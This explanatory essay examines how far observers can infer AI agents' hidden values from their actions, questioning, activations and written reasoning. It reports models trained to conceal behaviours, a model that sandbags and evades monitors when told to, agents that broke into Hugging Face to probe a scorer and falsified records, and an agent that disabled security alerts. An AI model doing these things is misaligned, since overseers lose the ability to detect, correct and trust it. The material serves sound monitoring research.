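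Values learned in training could be more stable than a role, or harder to detect, particularly if an agent has reasons to hide them. To test this, researchers would need agents whose trained values are known. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its preferences matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. But they tested the result by asking the model to choose between outcomes, and didn't ask an observer to infer the new values from its behaviour as an agent.

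## Tests that separate a data limit from a model limit

When an observer's accuracy levels off, researchers can give the observer more data or try a different observer, varying one thing at a time, and see whether accuracy changes. Sometimes they can also calculate or estimate the highest accuracy possible. The table shows which of the five sources of error (overlap in behaviour, a weak model class, too few examples, failed training and faulty labels) each result suggests.

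| Test | Result | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| More labelled agents | Accuracy keeps rising | Too few examples |
| | Accuracy stays flat | Any of the other four causes |
| More behaviour per agent | Accuracy rises | Noise in short records |
| | Accuracy stays flat | Identical behaviour, or an observer that can't use the extra acts |
| | Accuracy falls | Too few examples, a weak model class or failed training |
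| Larger versions of one network | Accuracy rises | A weak model class, or training that fails in small networks |
| | Accuracy falls | Too few examples or failed training |
| Different kinds of model | One does clearly better | The others were below the ceiling |
| | All do equally well | Overlap, faulty labels or a shared weakness |
| Ideal observer | It does much better than the trained one | A weak model class, too few examples or failed training |
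| | It does no better | Overlap in behaviour |
| Direct estimate of the ceiling | Far above the plateau | An observer below the ceiling, if the estimate is sound |
| | Below an accuracy already achieved | A faulty estimate |

### Adding data

To draw a learning curve, researchers train the same observer on a quarter, half and all of the labelled agents and test each version on the same new agents. Suppose the transformer in the 36-profile experiment scored 28.0%, 31.5% and 34.0%. The first doubling of the data would have added 3.5 points and the second 2.5. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, accuracy would level off at about 40%, so a shortage of games would account for about six points of the shortfall.

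A flat curve is harder to interpret. The linear observer that adds up an agent's two acts stays at 50% accuracy with any number of labelled agents, although the ceiling is 100%. A curve can also start flat and then rise, as with Paren's transformer, which was close to chance with 2,400 examples and reached 76% with 8,000.

Accuracy on the training examples helps separate the two limits, as it did with Paren's transformer. If an observer is right about nearly all its training games but only 34% of new ones, more training games would probably help. If it is right about only 34% of both, it may have failed to train, or higher accuracy may be impossible from those records. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends plotting the loss on training and validation data to detect underfitting, and trying different schedules for the size of the training steps.

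The second test gives the observer more behaviour from each agent. This can never lower the best achievable accuracy, because an ideal observer can ignore the extra acts. If accuracy falls, the cause must be the observer. Lundberg and colleagues explain why accuracy can fall when the number of labelled cases stays the same. Even if an expert could narrow the survey in their study to 1,000 features, a model that used only those features and pairs of them would have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

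Researchers could lengthen the records in the 36-profile experiment by combining several games with the same profile and counting the transformer's prediction for each game as one vote. In Starace and Soule's results, the transformer predicts the right outlook in 30% of Chaotic Good games and True Neutral in 17%. If the games are independent and these rates are accurate, correct votes would have a 95% chance of outnumbering True Neutral votes after about 70 games. For Lawful Neutral agents, the rates are 23% and 21%, so reaching the same probability would take about 2,500 games. That gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, in which case adding games wouldn't help.

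### Changing the observer

A test of network size should compare versions of one network trained on the same data and tuned with equal effort. Their settings may need to differ, because a step size that suits a small network may make a large one fail. If larger versions do better, the smaller ones were below the ceiling, but this may be because larger networks are easier to train. If accuracy stays the same over a wide range of sizes, capacity probably isn't the limit for that design. The width comparison in the 36-profile experiment comes closest to this test, but it covered only two widths.

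Researchers can also compare unrelated kinds of model, such as a transformer, a set of decision trees and a formula written by hand. If one does clearly better on new cases, the others had not reached the limit set by the data. Similar accuracy is much weaker evidence that the models have reached that limit, because different models can share a limitation.

One limitation that models can share is the record they receive. In the earlier example of agents who alternate and agents who toss a coin, the best possible accuracy is 99.9% from ten acts in order but only 88% from the total number of helpful acts. If researchers gave a dozen different models only the totals, all of them could level off at 88%. Someone might then mistake the ceiling for the totals for a limit on what can be inferred from the behaviour.

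The models may also get similar scores because they learn from the same small sample or favour the same simple rules. If the sample is too small to reveal a complicated pattern, they can all miss it.

Comparing two models' answers case by case is more informative than comparing their scores. Every ideal observer names the same hidden state for the same record, except where two states are equally probable. If two models both score 34% but often disagree about games that aren't close calls, at least one of them is below the ceiling, and combining them may do better than either alone. If they make the same mistakes, they may both be close to the ceiling, or they may share a weakness.

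### Many teams and one survey

The Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict children's life outcomes, compared an unusually large number of models. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that none of the submissions predicted any of the six outcomes very accurately. The best did only modestly better than an expert-designed linear regression with four variables.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 484 outcomes from the same survey. The researchers tried 17 kinds of model with many settings, up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They chose the best model on one set of data and scored it on another, so that luck in the selection wouldn't inflate the score. Most outcomes were still not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the winning models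 usually did little better than a very simple method. The winning models performed about as well as the best entries in the contest.

These models agreed closely, but they also had a lot in common. All of them learned from at most 2,121 families. Each used no more than 50 of the 15,000 or so available features, and the selection methods ranked features by how strongly each one correlated with the outcome on its own. Those methods could discard two features that mattered only in combination, like the two acts in the parity problem, before any model received them. The results show that common methods do poorly with this survey, but not how well the best possible method would do.

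Lundberg and colleagues investigated the causes through interviews with 40 families. Some causes arose after the last survey available to the models. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but after her father died she struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Others already existed, but the survey hadn't recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but a neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt all supported the family. Lola reported a grade average of 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04.

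The survey had also recorded some facts too coarsely. At nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being put out of the house. Her grade average was 1.25, and the model had predicted 2.71.

A better survey could have captured more about Lola and Hennessey, though not the death of Bella's father. The interviews didn't produce a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because each family seemed to need different ones. Adding questions also makes learning harder unless the number of families grows too.

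The interviews identify causes of error but don't measure how much each contributes. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately included more children whose grades were far from the prediction, so the sample isn't typical. Even if a fact convincingly explains a child's grades afterwards, a model might not have been able to use it to predict them. For example, many children with supportive relatives may still get poor grades. We therefore still don't know how much of the error in this survey is irreducible and how much is learning error.

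### An observer built from the rules of the game

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty when they know how the hidden state produces behaviour. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) consists of tasks in which the exact probability of each class is known for every case. This makes it possible to calculate a classifier's *expected accuracy*, the average of the true probabilities of the classes it names:

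expected accuracy = (1/n) · Σ P(Ŷᵢ | Xᵢ).

By luck, a test score can exceed the ceiling for its cases, even though expected accuracy on those cases cannot. If the ceiling is 60% in every case, an ideal observer will score 62% or more on nearly one in five tests of 500 cases.

The 36-profile experiment offers something close to this, because every encounter comes from a known set and has a fixed list of actions. Researchers could take the training games and count how often agents with each outlook chose each action in each encounter. Let n(y, e) be the number of times agents with outlook y made a choice in encounter e, and n(y, e, a) the number of times they chose action a. With three actions, a reasonable estimate of the probability of choosing a is

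P(a | e, y) = (n(y, e, a) + 1) / (n(y, e) + 3).

The added 1 and 3 ensure that an action nobody happened to choose in training doesn't get a probability of zero.

To classify a new game, the observer calculates a score for each outlook,

score(y) = log P(y) + Σ log P(aₜ | eₜ, y),

where the sum covers all the encounters in the game, and names the outlook with the highest score. This is Bayes' rule, on the assumption that each choice depends only on the outlook and the encounter.

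In the encounter with the warden, for example, the counts might show that Chaotic Evil agents accept the job 30% of the time, report the abuse 50% of the time and put off the decision otherwise. For Lawful Good agents, the figures might be 2% and 90%. Accepting would then multiply the odds of Chaotic Evil over Lawful Good by 15, while reporting would multiply them by 5/9. An agent that accepted once and reported abuse in four similar encounters would still be slightly more likely to be Chaotic Evil, at odds of 1.4 to 1.

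Small differences in behaviour can add up over a game. If agents with one outlook chose a certain action 60% of the time and agents with another chose it 50% of the time, an ideal observer who saw 50 such choices could tell the two outlooks apart with about 76% accuracy.

This observer also has much less to learn than the transformer. The training games contain 467,612 steps with an encounter or an item. If 80 different encounters made up five sixths of these steps, the observer would have an average of about 540 choices for each combination of outlook and encounter. Not all of these choices would be independent, because an agent that puts off a decision can face it again. Agents can also react to an encounter from a neighbouring room, and those choices would need to be counted separately.

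Motivation can also affect choices, as it did for the Speed agent that reported the warden. The observer could keep separate counts for all 36 profiles, with about 135 choices for each combination. Starace and Soule's Naive Bayes classifier was a simpler version of this method, but it used totals for the whole game, which didn't show which encounter each action came from.

If the observer scored 50% on the test games, the ceiling would have to be around 50% or higher, and the transformer's 34.0% would reflect a weak design, too few games or failed training. The observer's score would not show that actions reveal moral outlooks equally well elsewhere, since the counts would record only how one version of Llama behaves in one set of encounters.

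A score near 34% would suggest that the transformer had found most of what the choices reveal when taken one at a time. It wouldn't establish the limit set by the data, because this observer ignores the order of the choices, the agent's movements and the wording of its questions. The observer also assumes that the choices are independent, which is doubtful because the agent can see up to seven earlier turns when it chooses an action. A score far below 34% would mean that the transformer was using some of the evidence the observer ignores, or that the independence assumption was badly wrong.

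Researchers could check the assumption that real choices follow the simple model by generating artificial games from its estimated probabilities and classifying those as well. If the observer classifies 60% of the artificial games correctly but only 34% of the real ones, the assumption is wrong, and a better model of the choices might raise accuracy on real games.

A more demanding version would not use the counts. Anyone can download Llama 3.1-8B, so researchers could calculate how likely it was to produce the recorded questions and actions under each of the 36 prompts. They would need the original sampling settings and an estimate of how often games with each profile passed the consistency test, which they could get by generating new games.

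The agent sees its own earlier reasons when it chooses, but the classifiers don't receive them. An observer who also used those reasons would have a ceiling at least as high as the classifiers'. If even that observer scored only 34%, the plateau would almost certainly be a ceiling for these games. Starace and Soule report neither this calculation nor the one based on counts.

### Estimating the ceiling from uncertain labels

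When the process is unknown, researchers can sometimes estimate the Bayes error from *soft labels*. A soft label gives the probability of each class, whereas a *hard label* gives only a single class. For two classes, the best possible guess about a case is wrong with probability min(p, 1−p), where p is the true probability of the first class. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes error by averaging this probability over many cases.

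In the toy case with a single encounter, 70% of acts are helpful. The smaller probability is 3/7 after a helpful act and 1/3 after a refusal, so its average is 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.4, which is the Bayes error calculated earlier. The method needs neither a classifier nor the behaviour. With 1,000 exact soft labels, the estimate is within about two percentage points of the true Bayes error at least 95% of the time.

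Exact soft labels are rarely available, so researchers often ask several people to label each case and use the proportions. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and three people label each case independently. All three agree 28% of the time, which makes the case look certain. The other 72% of the time, the smaller share is 1/3, so the estimated error averages 0.72 × 1/3 = 24%, when the true figure is 40%. With one label per case, the estimate is always zero.

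*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the bias from having too few labels always makes the ceiling look too high. Doubling the number of labels per case roughly halves the bias when the classes are well separated, but reduces it less when many cases are close to 50–50. For one set of images with about 50 labels each, the paper shows that the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points; the earlier bound was 55.7.

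On those images, Ishida and colleagues found that a classifier had a lower error rate than the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible. Too few labels couldn't explain this, because that would make the estimate too low. The likely reason is that the original labels came from people who saw more detailed images, while the 50 later labellers saw shrunken versions and were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against the later labels, its error was about the same as the estimate or slightly higher.

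Suitable labels are even harder to find for hidden beliefs and values. If 50 people read a game and guess the agent's outlook, the spread of their guesses shows how much they disagree, but it may not match the probability of each outlook given the game. They might all make the same mistake, or miss a pattern that identifies the outlook with certainty. The assigned outlook doesn't give these probabilities either, because each game has only one and a long game is unlikely ever to recur.

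A classifier's own probabilities aren't a safe substitute for soft labels, even when they are *calibrated*, which means, for example, that the classifier is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. If nine outlooks are equally common, a classifier that always gives each one a probability of 1/9 is perfectly calibrated. Using its probabilities as soft labels would suggest an accuracy ceiling of 11%, even if the games revealed every outlook.

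Ushio and colleagues give the same warning for problems with two classes. They show that the Bayes error can still be estimated from imperfect soft labels if these rank the cases correctly from least to most probable. *Isotonic calibration* adjusts the soft labels to fit one hard label per case without changing their order, and the estimate then approaches the true Bayes error as the number of cases grows. To compare methods on real data, they used a procedure called FeeBee, which adds known amounts of noise to the labels and checks whether the estimate changes as it should. For example, flipping 20% of labels at random should raise a true Bayes error of 10% to 26%.

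Other methods estimate the Bayes error from ordinary labelled cases. One classifies each case by copying the label of the most similar case in another part of the sample. With unlimited data and two classes, this method's error is at least the Bayes error β and at most 2β(1−β). If its error were 32%, β would lie between 20% and 32%. But with limited data, the most similar case may not be very similar, and both figures can be much too high. *ProbabilityBench* tests such estimators against a known ceiling and notes that their bounds aren't confidence intervals for a finite sample.

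The choice of estimator can change the conclusion. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation Based on Instance-Level* (2026) estimated how much of a classifier's error was irreducible on a dataset of texts that people had labelled with emotions. For the same classifier, the estimate ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the entropy estimator. A figure above 100% means the classifier did better than its supposed limit, which the paper treats as a warning about the estimate. Its firmest claim is that at least about 33% of the error was irreducible.

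A ceiling on accuracy may also be the wrong thing to estimate, because an observer that always names the more common state can be right most of the time. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) therefore considers the best possible *balanced error rate*, the average of the error rates for the two states. An observer that always names the same state has a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as one that guesses at random.

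### Changing limits on human movement

A limit on predictability can depend heavily on how behaviour is recorded. In 2010, Chaoming Song and colleagues used data from 45,000 mobile phone users to claim that people's movements are up to 93% predictable. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) recounts later findings that this limit rises when researchers record locations more often and falls when they divide the map more finely.

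Recording someone's location more often can raise an observer's accuracy without helping the observer predict any moves. If a person moves four times a day and the record has one entry an hour, an observer who always predicts that the person will stay put is right for 20 of 24 entries, or 83%. With an entry every five minutes, the same observer is right for 284 of 288, or 98.6%, but still misses every move. The 2016 paper argues that the high limits mostly reflect people staying where they are. Its own approach, based on movement, gave a limit of about 71%.

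That figure doesn't refute the 93%, because the two limits apply to different predictions. People often stay put, which helps in predicting where a phone will be in an hour but not where a person will go next.

Other revisions concerned the calculation. *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) reports that some later studies estimated entropy with one base of logarithm and converted it into a limit on accuracy with another. For example, an entropy of 0.8 bits is 0.55 in natural logarithms. For a person who visits 50 places, Fano's inequality gives a limit of about 93% for 0.8 bits, but mistakenly entering 0.55 raises it to about 95%.

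Knowledge of geography also changes the limit. If roads allow someone to reach only ten of the 50 places next, the same 0.8 bits of uncertainty give a limit of about 90%, because the uncertainty is spread over fewer alternatives. The 2018 paper describes earlier work that used such constraints to refine the limit.

By contrast, the error that Han and colleagues found for drivers' road choices made the limit too low, because compression usually overstates the entropy of short records.

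A published upper bound on accuracy applies only to one representation of the data and one question about it, and it is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. If researchers found that nobody could identify agents' outlooks from their choices in a single game more than 34% of the time, an observer who also read the agents' questions, or who saw ten games by each agent, might still do better.

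## What evidence beyond actions adds

An observer who can learn no more from an agent's actions can put the agent in a situation chosen to reveal its beliefs or values, question it, or read any reasoning it wrote before acting. If the agent is a neural network, the observer may also be able to look at its internal activity.

If Z is the extra evidence, the information in the whole record is

I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X).

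The last term is the information Z adds for an observer who has already seen the behaviour. It is never negative, but it is zero if Z only repeats information already in the actions. A given observer may also be unable to use the added information, which may be why the agents' questions didn't improve a recurrent network's accuracy in the 36-profile experiment.

### Situations in which the hypotheses disagree

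The sympathetic and reputation-seeking agents who both help strangers 70% of the time might behave differently when nobody is watching. Suppose the sympathetic agents still help 70% of the time, but the reputation-seekers help only 20% of the time. The best possible accuracy in telling them apart is then 75% after one act and 89% after five.

An observer who can choose among several situations can calculate how many bits of information one act would provide on average in each, and pick the one that would provide the most.

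| Situation | Sympathetic agents help | Reputation-seekers help | Information from one act | Best accuracy from one act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help, in public | 70% | 70% | 0 bits | 50% |
| Ordinary help, nobody watching | 70% | 20% | 0.19 bits | 75% |
| Dangerous rescue, nobody watching | 10% | 1% | 0.03 bits | 54.5% |

Sympathetic agents are ten times as likely as the other type to attempt the dangerous rescue, but both types nearly always refuse, so the observer usually learns very little. After each act, the observer updates the probabilities and recalculates which situation would be most useful, because that depends on which hypotheses are still plausible.

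The trusted forecast that distinguished Ada from Ben was one such situation. In the 36-profile game, an encounter where the law requires an agent to hurt someone should distinguish Lawful Good from Neutral Good better than one where both outlooks favour the same act of kindness.

This method assumes that the agent sees the situation as the observer does. Suppose a reputation-seeker suspects a hidden camera in half of its private encounters and behaves in those as it would in public. It then helps in 45% of private encounters, and the best accuracy an observer can achieve from one act falls from 75% to 62.5%. An AI agent that suspects a test may likewise behave as it would under supervision. The method also needs a list of hypotheses and a prediction from each, and an observer looking for an unknown motive has neither.

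### Questioning an agent that has something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an observer can find a hidden trait without such a list. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

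They taught each behaviour to some models through conversations that demonstrated it, and to others through 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive replies or by a method that also penalised confessions. Each behaviour therefore appears in four models.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chatted with a target model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a classifier judged any of the guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

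With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This isn't comparable to the 34.0% in the 36-profile experiment, because this investigator had ten guesses and no fixed list to choose from.

An agent's answer to a question about its motives is also an action, and the agent can choose it to mislead. If sympathetic agents and reputation-seekers both say that they help because they care, asking them leaves the ceiling on accuracy at 50%. The models in *AuditBench* rarely confessed, but some showed their hidden behaviour in ordinary conversation, where the investigator reliably found flattery and self-promotion.

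Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator ways to get around the training against confessions. With *prefilling*, it writes the start of the target's reply and the target continues. With *user sampling*, it has the target write the user's next message instead of a reply. With *text completion*, it gives the target plain text to continue, outside any conversation. These tools didn't help when the investigator had to think of every prompt itself, but helped a lot when another model generated many varied prompts for it.

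| What the investigator had | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three tools, writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Most of this gain came from the models trained on documents. With the helper, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that had learned to imitate evasive replies, and in 82.6% of runs on those also penalised for confessing. The overall success rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% for the models trained on conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from written descriptions may reproduce those descriptions when it continues a text, but an agent whose values came from another source might not.

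The hardest targets had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing. Adding a tool to chat never raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve additions lowered it.

Questions can also help an observer find a revealing situation. With chat alone, the investigator rarely uncovered the bias of the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator used user sampling with the helper, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different AI companies, which exposed the bias. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with the document-trained version and 14 of 16 with the conversation-trained version, when both had been trained to imitate evasive replies.

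Situations prepared in advance were less useful overall. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each target through 106 scenarios from an auditing program called Petri and let the investigator read the 50 most striking transcripts. The investigator detected deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. Many of the scenarios were about high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the 14 behaviours. The investigator also questioned the target only about a third as often when it had transcripts to read.

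### Looking at internal activations

*Activations* are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. In a language model, the last layer's activations determine the probability of every next token, and the output is drawn at random from these probabilities. For a fixed input, the hidden state can therefore influence the output only through the activations. The complete activations then contain at least as much information about the hidden state as the output does, by the data processing inequality.

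Internal activations can contain far more information than actions. Suppose the types that help 80% and 60% of the time are neural networks. An observer who sees one act can identify the type with 60% accuracy, but one who reads the probability of helping from the last layer can identify it immediately. That probability doesn't distinguish the types that both help 70% of the time. An earlier layer might, for example if only the reputation-seeker's network computes whether anyone is watching.

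This guarantee applies only to the complete activations. A single layer can contain less information than the output if the hidden trait depends on what later layers do. An observer must also be able to extract the information, which was at issue in the dispute over how powerful a probe should be.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator five tools for examining or changing activations, each working on one layer. A *sparse autoencoder*, for example, splits the activations into features that researchers can label. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Steering* adds a fixed pattern to the activations to change how the target responds.

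The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models that had learned to imitate evasive replies. The rate stayed at about 34% on their conversation-trained counterparts. On models penalised for confessing, the rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

The tools helped a lot in some cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, which prompted the investigator to ask about policy. But two of the tools that only prompt the model, prefilling and text completion with the helper, succeeded slightly more often, in 15 runs each.

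Steering models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. An ideal observer would have discounted the confessions, so the drop reflects the investigator's limits.

In another case, the target's hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder found a relevant clue, features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool finds useful evidence but the investigator fails to use it. A stronger investigator might get more from the same tools.

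People have also carried out such audits. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had trained a model to conceal. In another exercise that year, the models' outputs alone weren't enough to identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

These results may not carry over well to values that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model briefly on one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces in its activations. Also, some of the behaviours, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, are closer to habits than values.

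### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gives observers a chance to see a model's intentions. A model may need to write down its steps to solve a hard problem, or it may do so only by habit. In the second case, it could stop writing them down and still carry out the task.

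*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that reading an agent's reasoning improved detection when the agent stated its hidden task in its reasoning but showed no sign of it in its actions. Even an ideal observer of the actions would have lacked this information. The researchers still relied mainly on monitors given only the actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or misleading.

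*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison with two small models that run their input through the same layers several times. Monitorability scores were much lower when the monitor saw only actions than when it saw the reasoning or all the messages. The action-only scores also varied greatly between tasks. With four passes through the layers, the larger model scored about 96% on a task involving legal judgement but only 4% on tasks about health and safety. These scores left little room for reasoning to improve monitoring on the legal task, but a lot on the other two.

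### When the reasoning leaves out the motive

A model's written reasoning can be informative even if it is often misleading. A common objection is that it may not reflect the real cause of an action, since a model could choose an action for one reason and write down another.

Suppose the two types that both help 70% of the time write a note after each encounter. Sympathetic agents always write about the stranger's needs. Reputation-seekers mention being seen in 40% of their notes and otherwise write exactly what a sympathetic agent would. An observer who reads one note can identify the writer's type correctly 70% of the time. With five independent notes from the same writer, this rises to 96%, even though most of the reputation-seekers' notes conceal their motive. If reputation-seekers learn to mention being seen in only 5% of their notes, five notes allow 61% accuracy at best.

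*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also argues that monitoring requires the model to write down the reasoning that matters for dangerous tasks in a form a monitor can understand, but doesn't require the written reasoning to be completely faithful. Monitoring fails if the model reasons without writing anything or hides its meaning in a code.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two properties of written reasoning. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow it, and *coverage* is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The advanced models they tested scored highly on both. But good coverage doesn't guarantee that a motive is visible, because the reasoning can include every step towards a goal without including why the model pursues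 it. Emmons and colleagues also say their method can't replace tests on models that try to evade a monitor.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that the decisive measure is how often a monitor detects dangerous behaviour. A model can score well on measures of its reasoning while a monitor still misses its dangerous behaviour. A convincing rationalisation can also mislead a monitor even if the model didn't intend to deceive.

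More recent evidence strengthens the objection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes avoided detection by the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

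The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for control over its reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a passage of OpenAI's system card quoted by The Stack, Astra's monitorability was also significantly lower at most output lengths when the monitor had the full context. Giving the monitor the actions as well as the reasoning therefore didn't make up for the loss.

OpenAI says its findings about evasion come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring. These findings are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it usually does. But Astra's system card, as quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations.

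OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning, and suggested that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit Korbak and colleagues' distinction, since a model that needs to write down its steps is less able to leave them out.

OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour or less detection. If a monitor caught 80% of the older model's violations, half as many flags could mean that Astra committed half as many violations, or that it committed just as many and the monitor caught only 40%. The flag counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI cites other tests in which Astra kept to its authorised limits better, which supports the first.

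Future models could reason in ways that are even harder to monitor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concerns about Astra's looped design, mainly that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says the results show the need for ways of auditing models that don't depend on their written reasoning.

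### Inferring motive after an incident

An incident in July 2026 shows what reasoning can add to a record of actions. During an OpenAI test of hacking skills, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the help of a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged.

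An observer couldn't tell from the break-in alone whether the agents wanted solutions to their tasks, information about how the test scored them, or more computing resources, or were joining in because other agents had asked them to. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and less by stealing solutions.

To study the agents' motives, the investigators had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The model could assign several motives to each agent.

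| Motive found in the agent's record | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

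At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two motives, so identifying their main motive required a further judgement. The AI model classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or earlier attempts. METR says these two motives were often hard to separate and that it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful, so some may not have had a main motive.

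Other evidence supports METR's conclusion. The agents had already found a way to work out the required answers, and many were convinced their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. But they believed the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

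Someone who saw only their actions might have concluded that they didn't care about passing, since they had the answers and kept looking for something else. Their reasoning suggests that many did want to pass but had a false belief about how. Similarly, someone who sees a man take the long way to work might think he prefers that route, when in fact he thinks the bridge is closed. Here, the observer could look for such a belief in the written reasoning.

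Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. At least one reasoned that its own chance of success was probably already close to zero, so it had little to lose. An agent that thought it could still pass would have had to care more about the others to take the same risk. The action alone looks like a sign of great concern in either case because, as with Ada and Ben, a difference in belief can offset a difference in value.

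The reasoning may have been more reliable than the record of actions in one respect. The agents had falsified actions in about 7% of the records, although the cases METR found were all small tests. The agents expected the scorer to look at their actions but apparently not at their reasoning, and METR saw little interest in altering the reasoning. If agents expected someone to read their reasoning, they might write it differently.

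METR's interpretation also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the records. Instances of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR also couldn't rule out that the model had been deceptive. The investigators checked some of its work, but the records were too long for them to read in full.

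Nobody knows the agents' true motives, so METR couldn't measure how accurate its inferences were. Researchers could estimate that accuracy by using the same method on agents whose motives they had set themselves. They might also learn more by letting agents like these choose between solutions to their tasks and a description of the scorer. METR couldn't try this with the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

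## What the limits mean for monitoring AI agents

According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), an AI agent working inside OpenAI switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too.

A monitor could be used to detect this agent's harmful act, which was switching off the alerts. It could also be used to infer the agent's goal, which seems to have been to do what the user asked, or to certify that the agent holds a value, such as respect for human oversight.

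Detecting the act doesn't require inferring a hidden state. Someone could notice that the alerts had stopped and turn them back on without knowing why it had happened. Inferring the goal is harder, but it helps in deciding what to do next, since a misunderstanding and an attempt to escape monitoring need different responses. Certifying a value is hardest, because it is a claim about how the agent will act in situations that nobody has observed yet.

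| Limit | Detecting a harmful act | Inferring a goal | Certifying a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different hidden states produce the same behaviour | Little effect if the harm is visible | Matters when two goals require the same acts | Rules out certainty from behaviour alone |
| The observer is weak or has too few examples | Missed acts and false alarms | Wrong goals | Wrong values |
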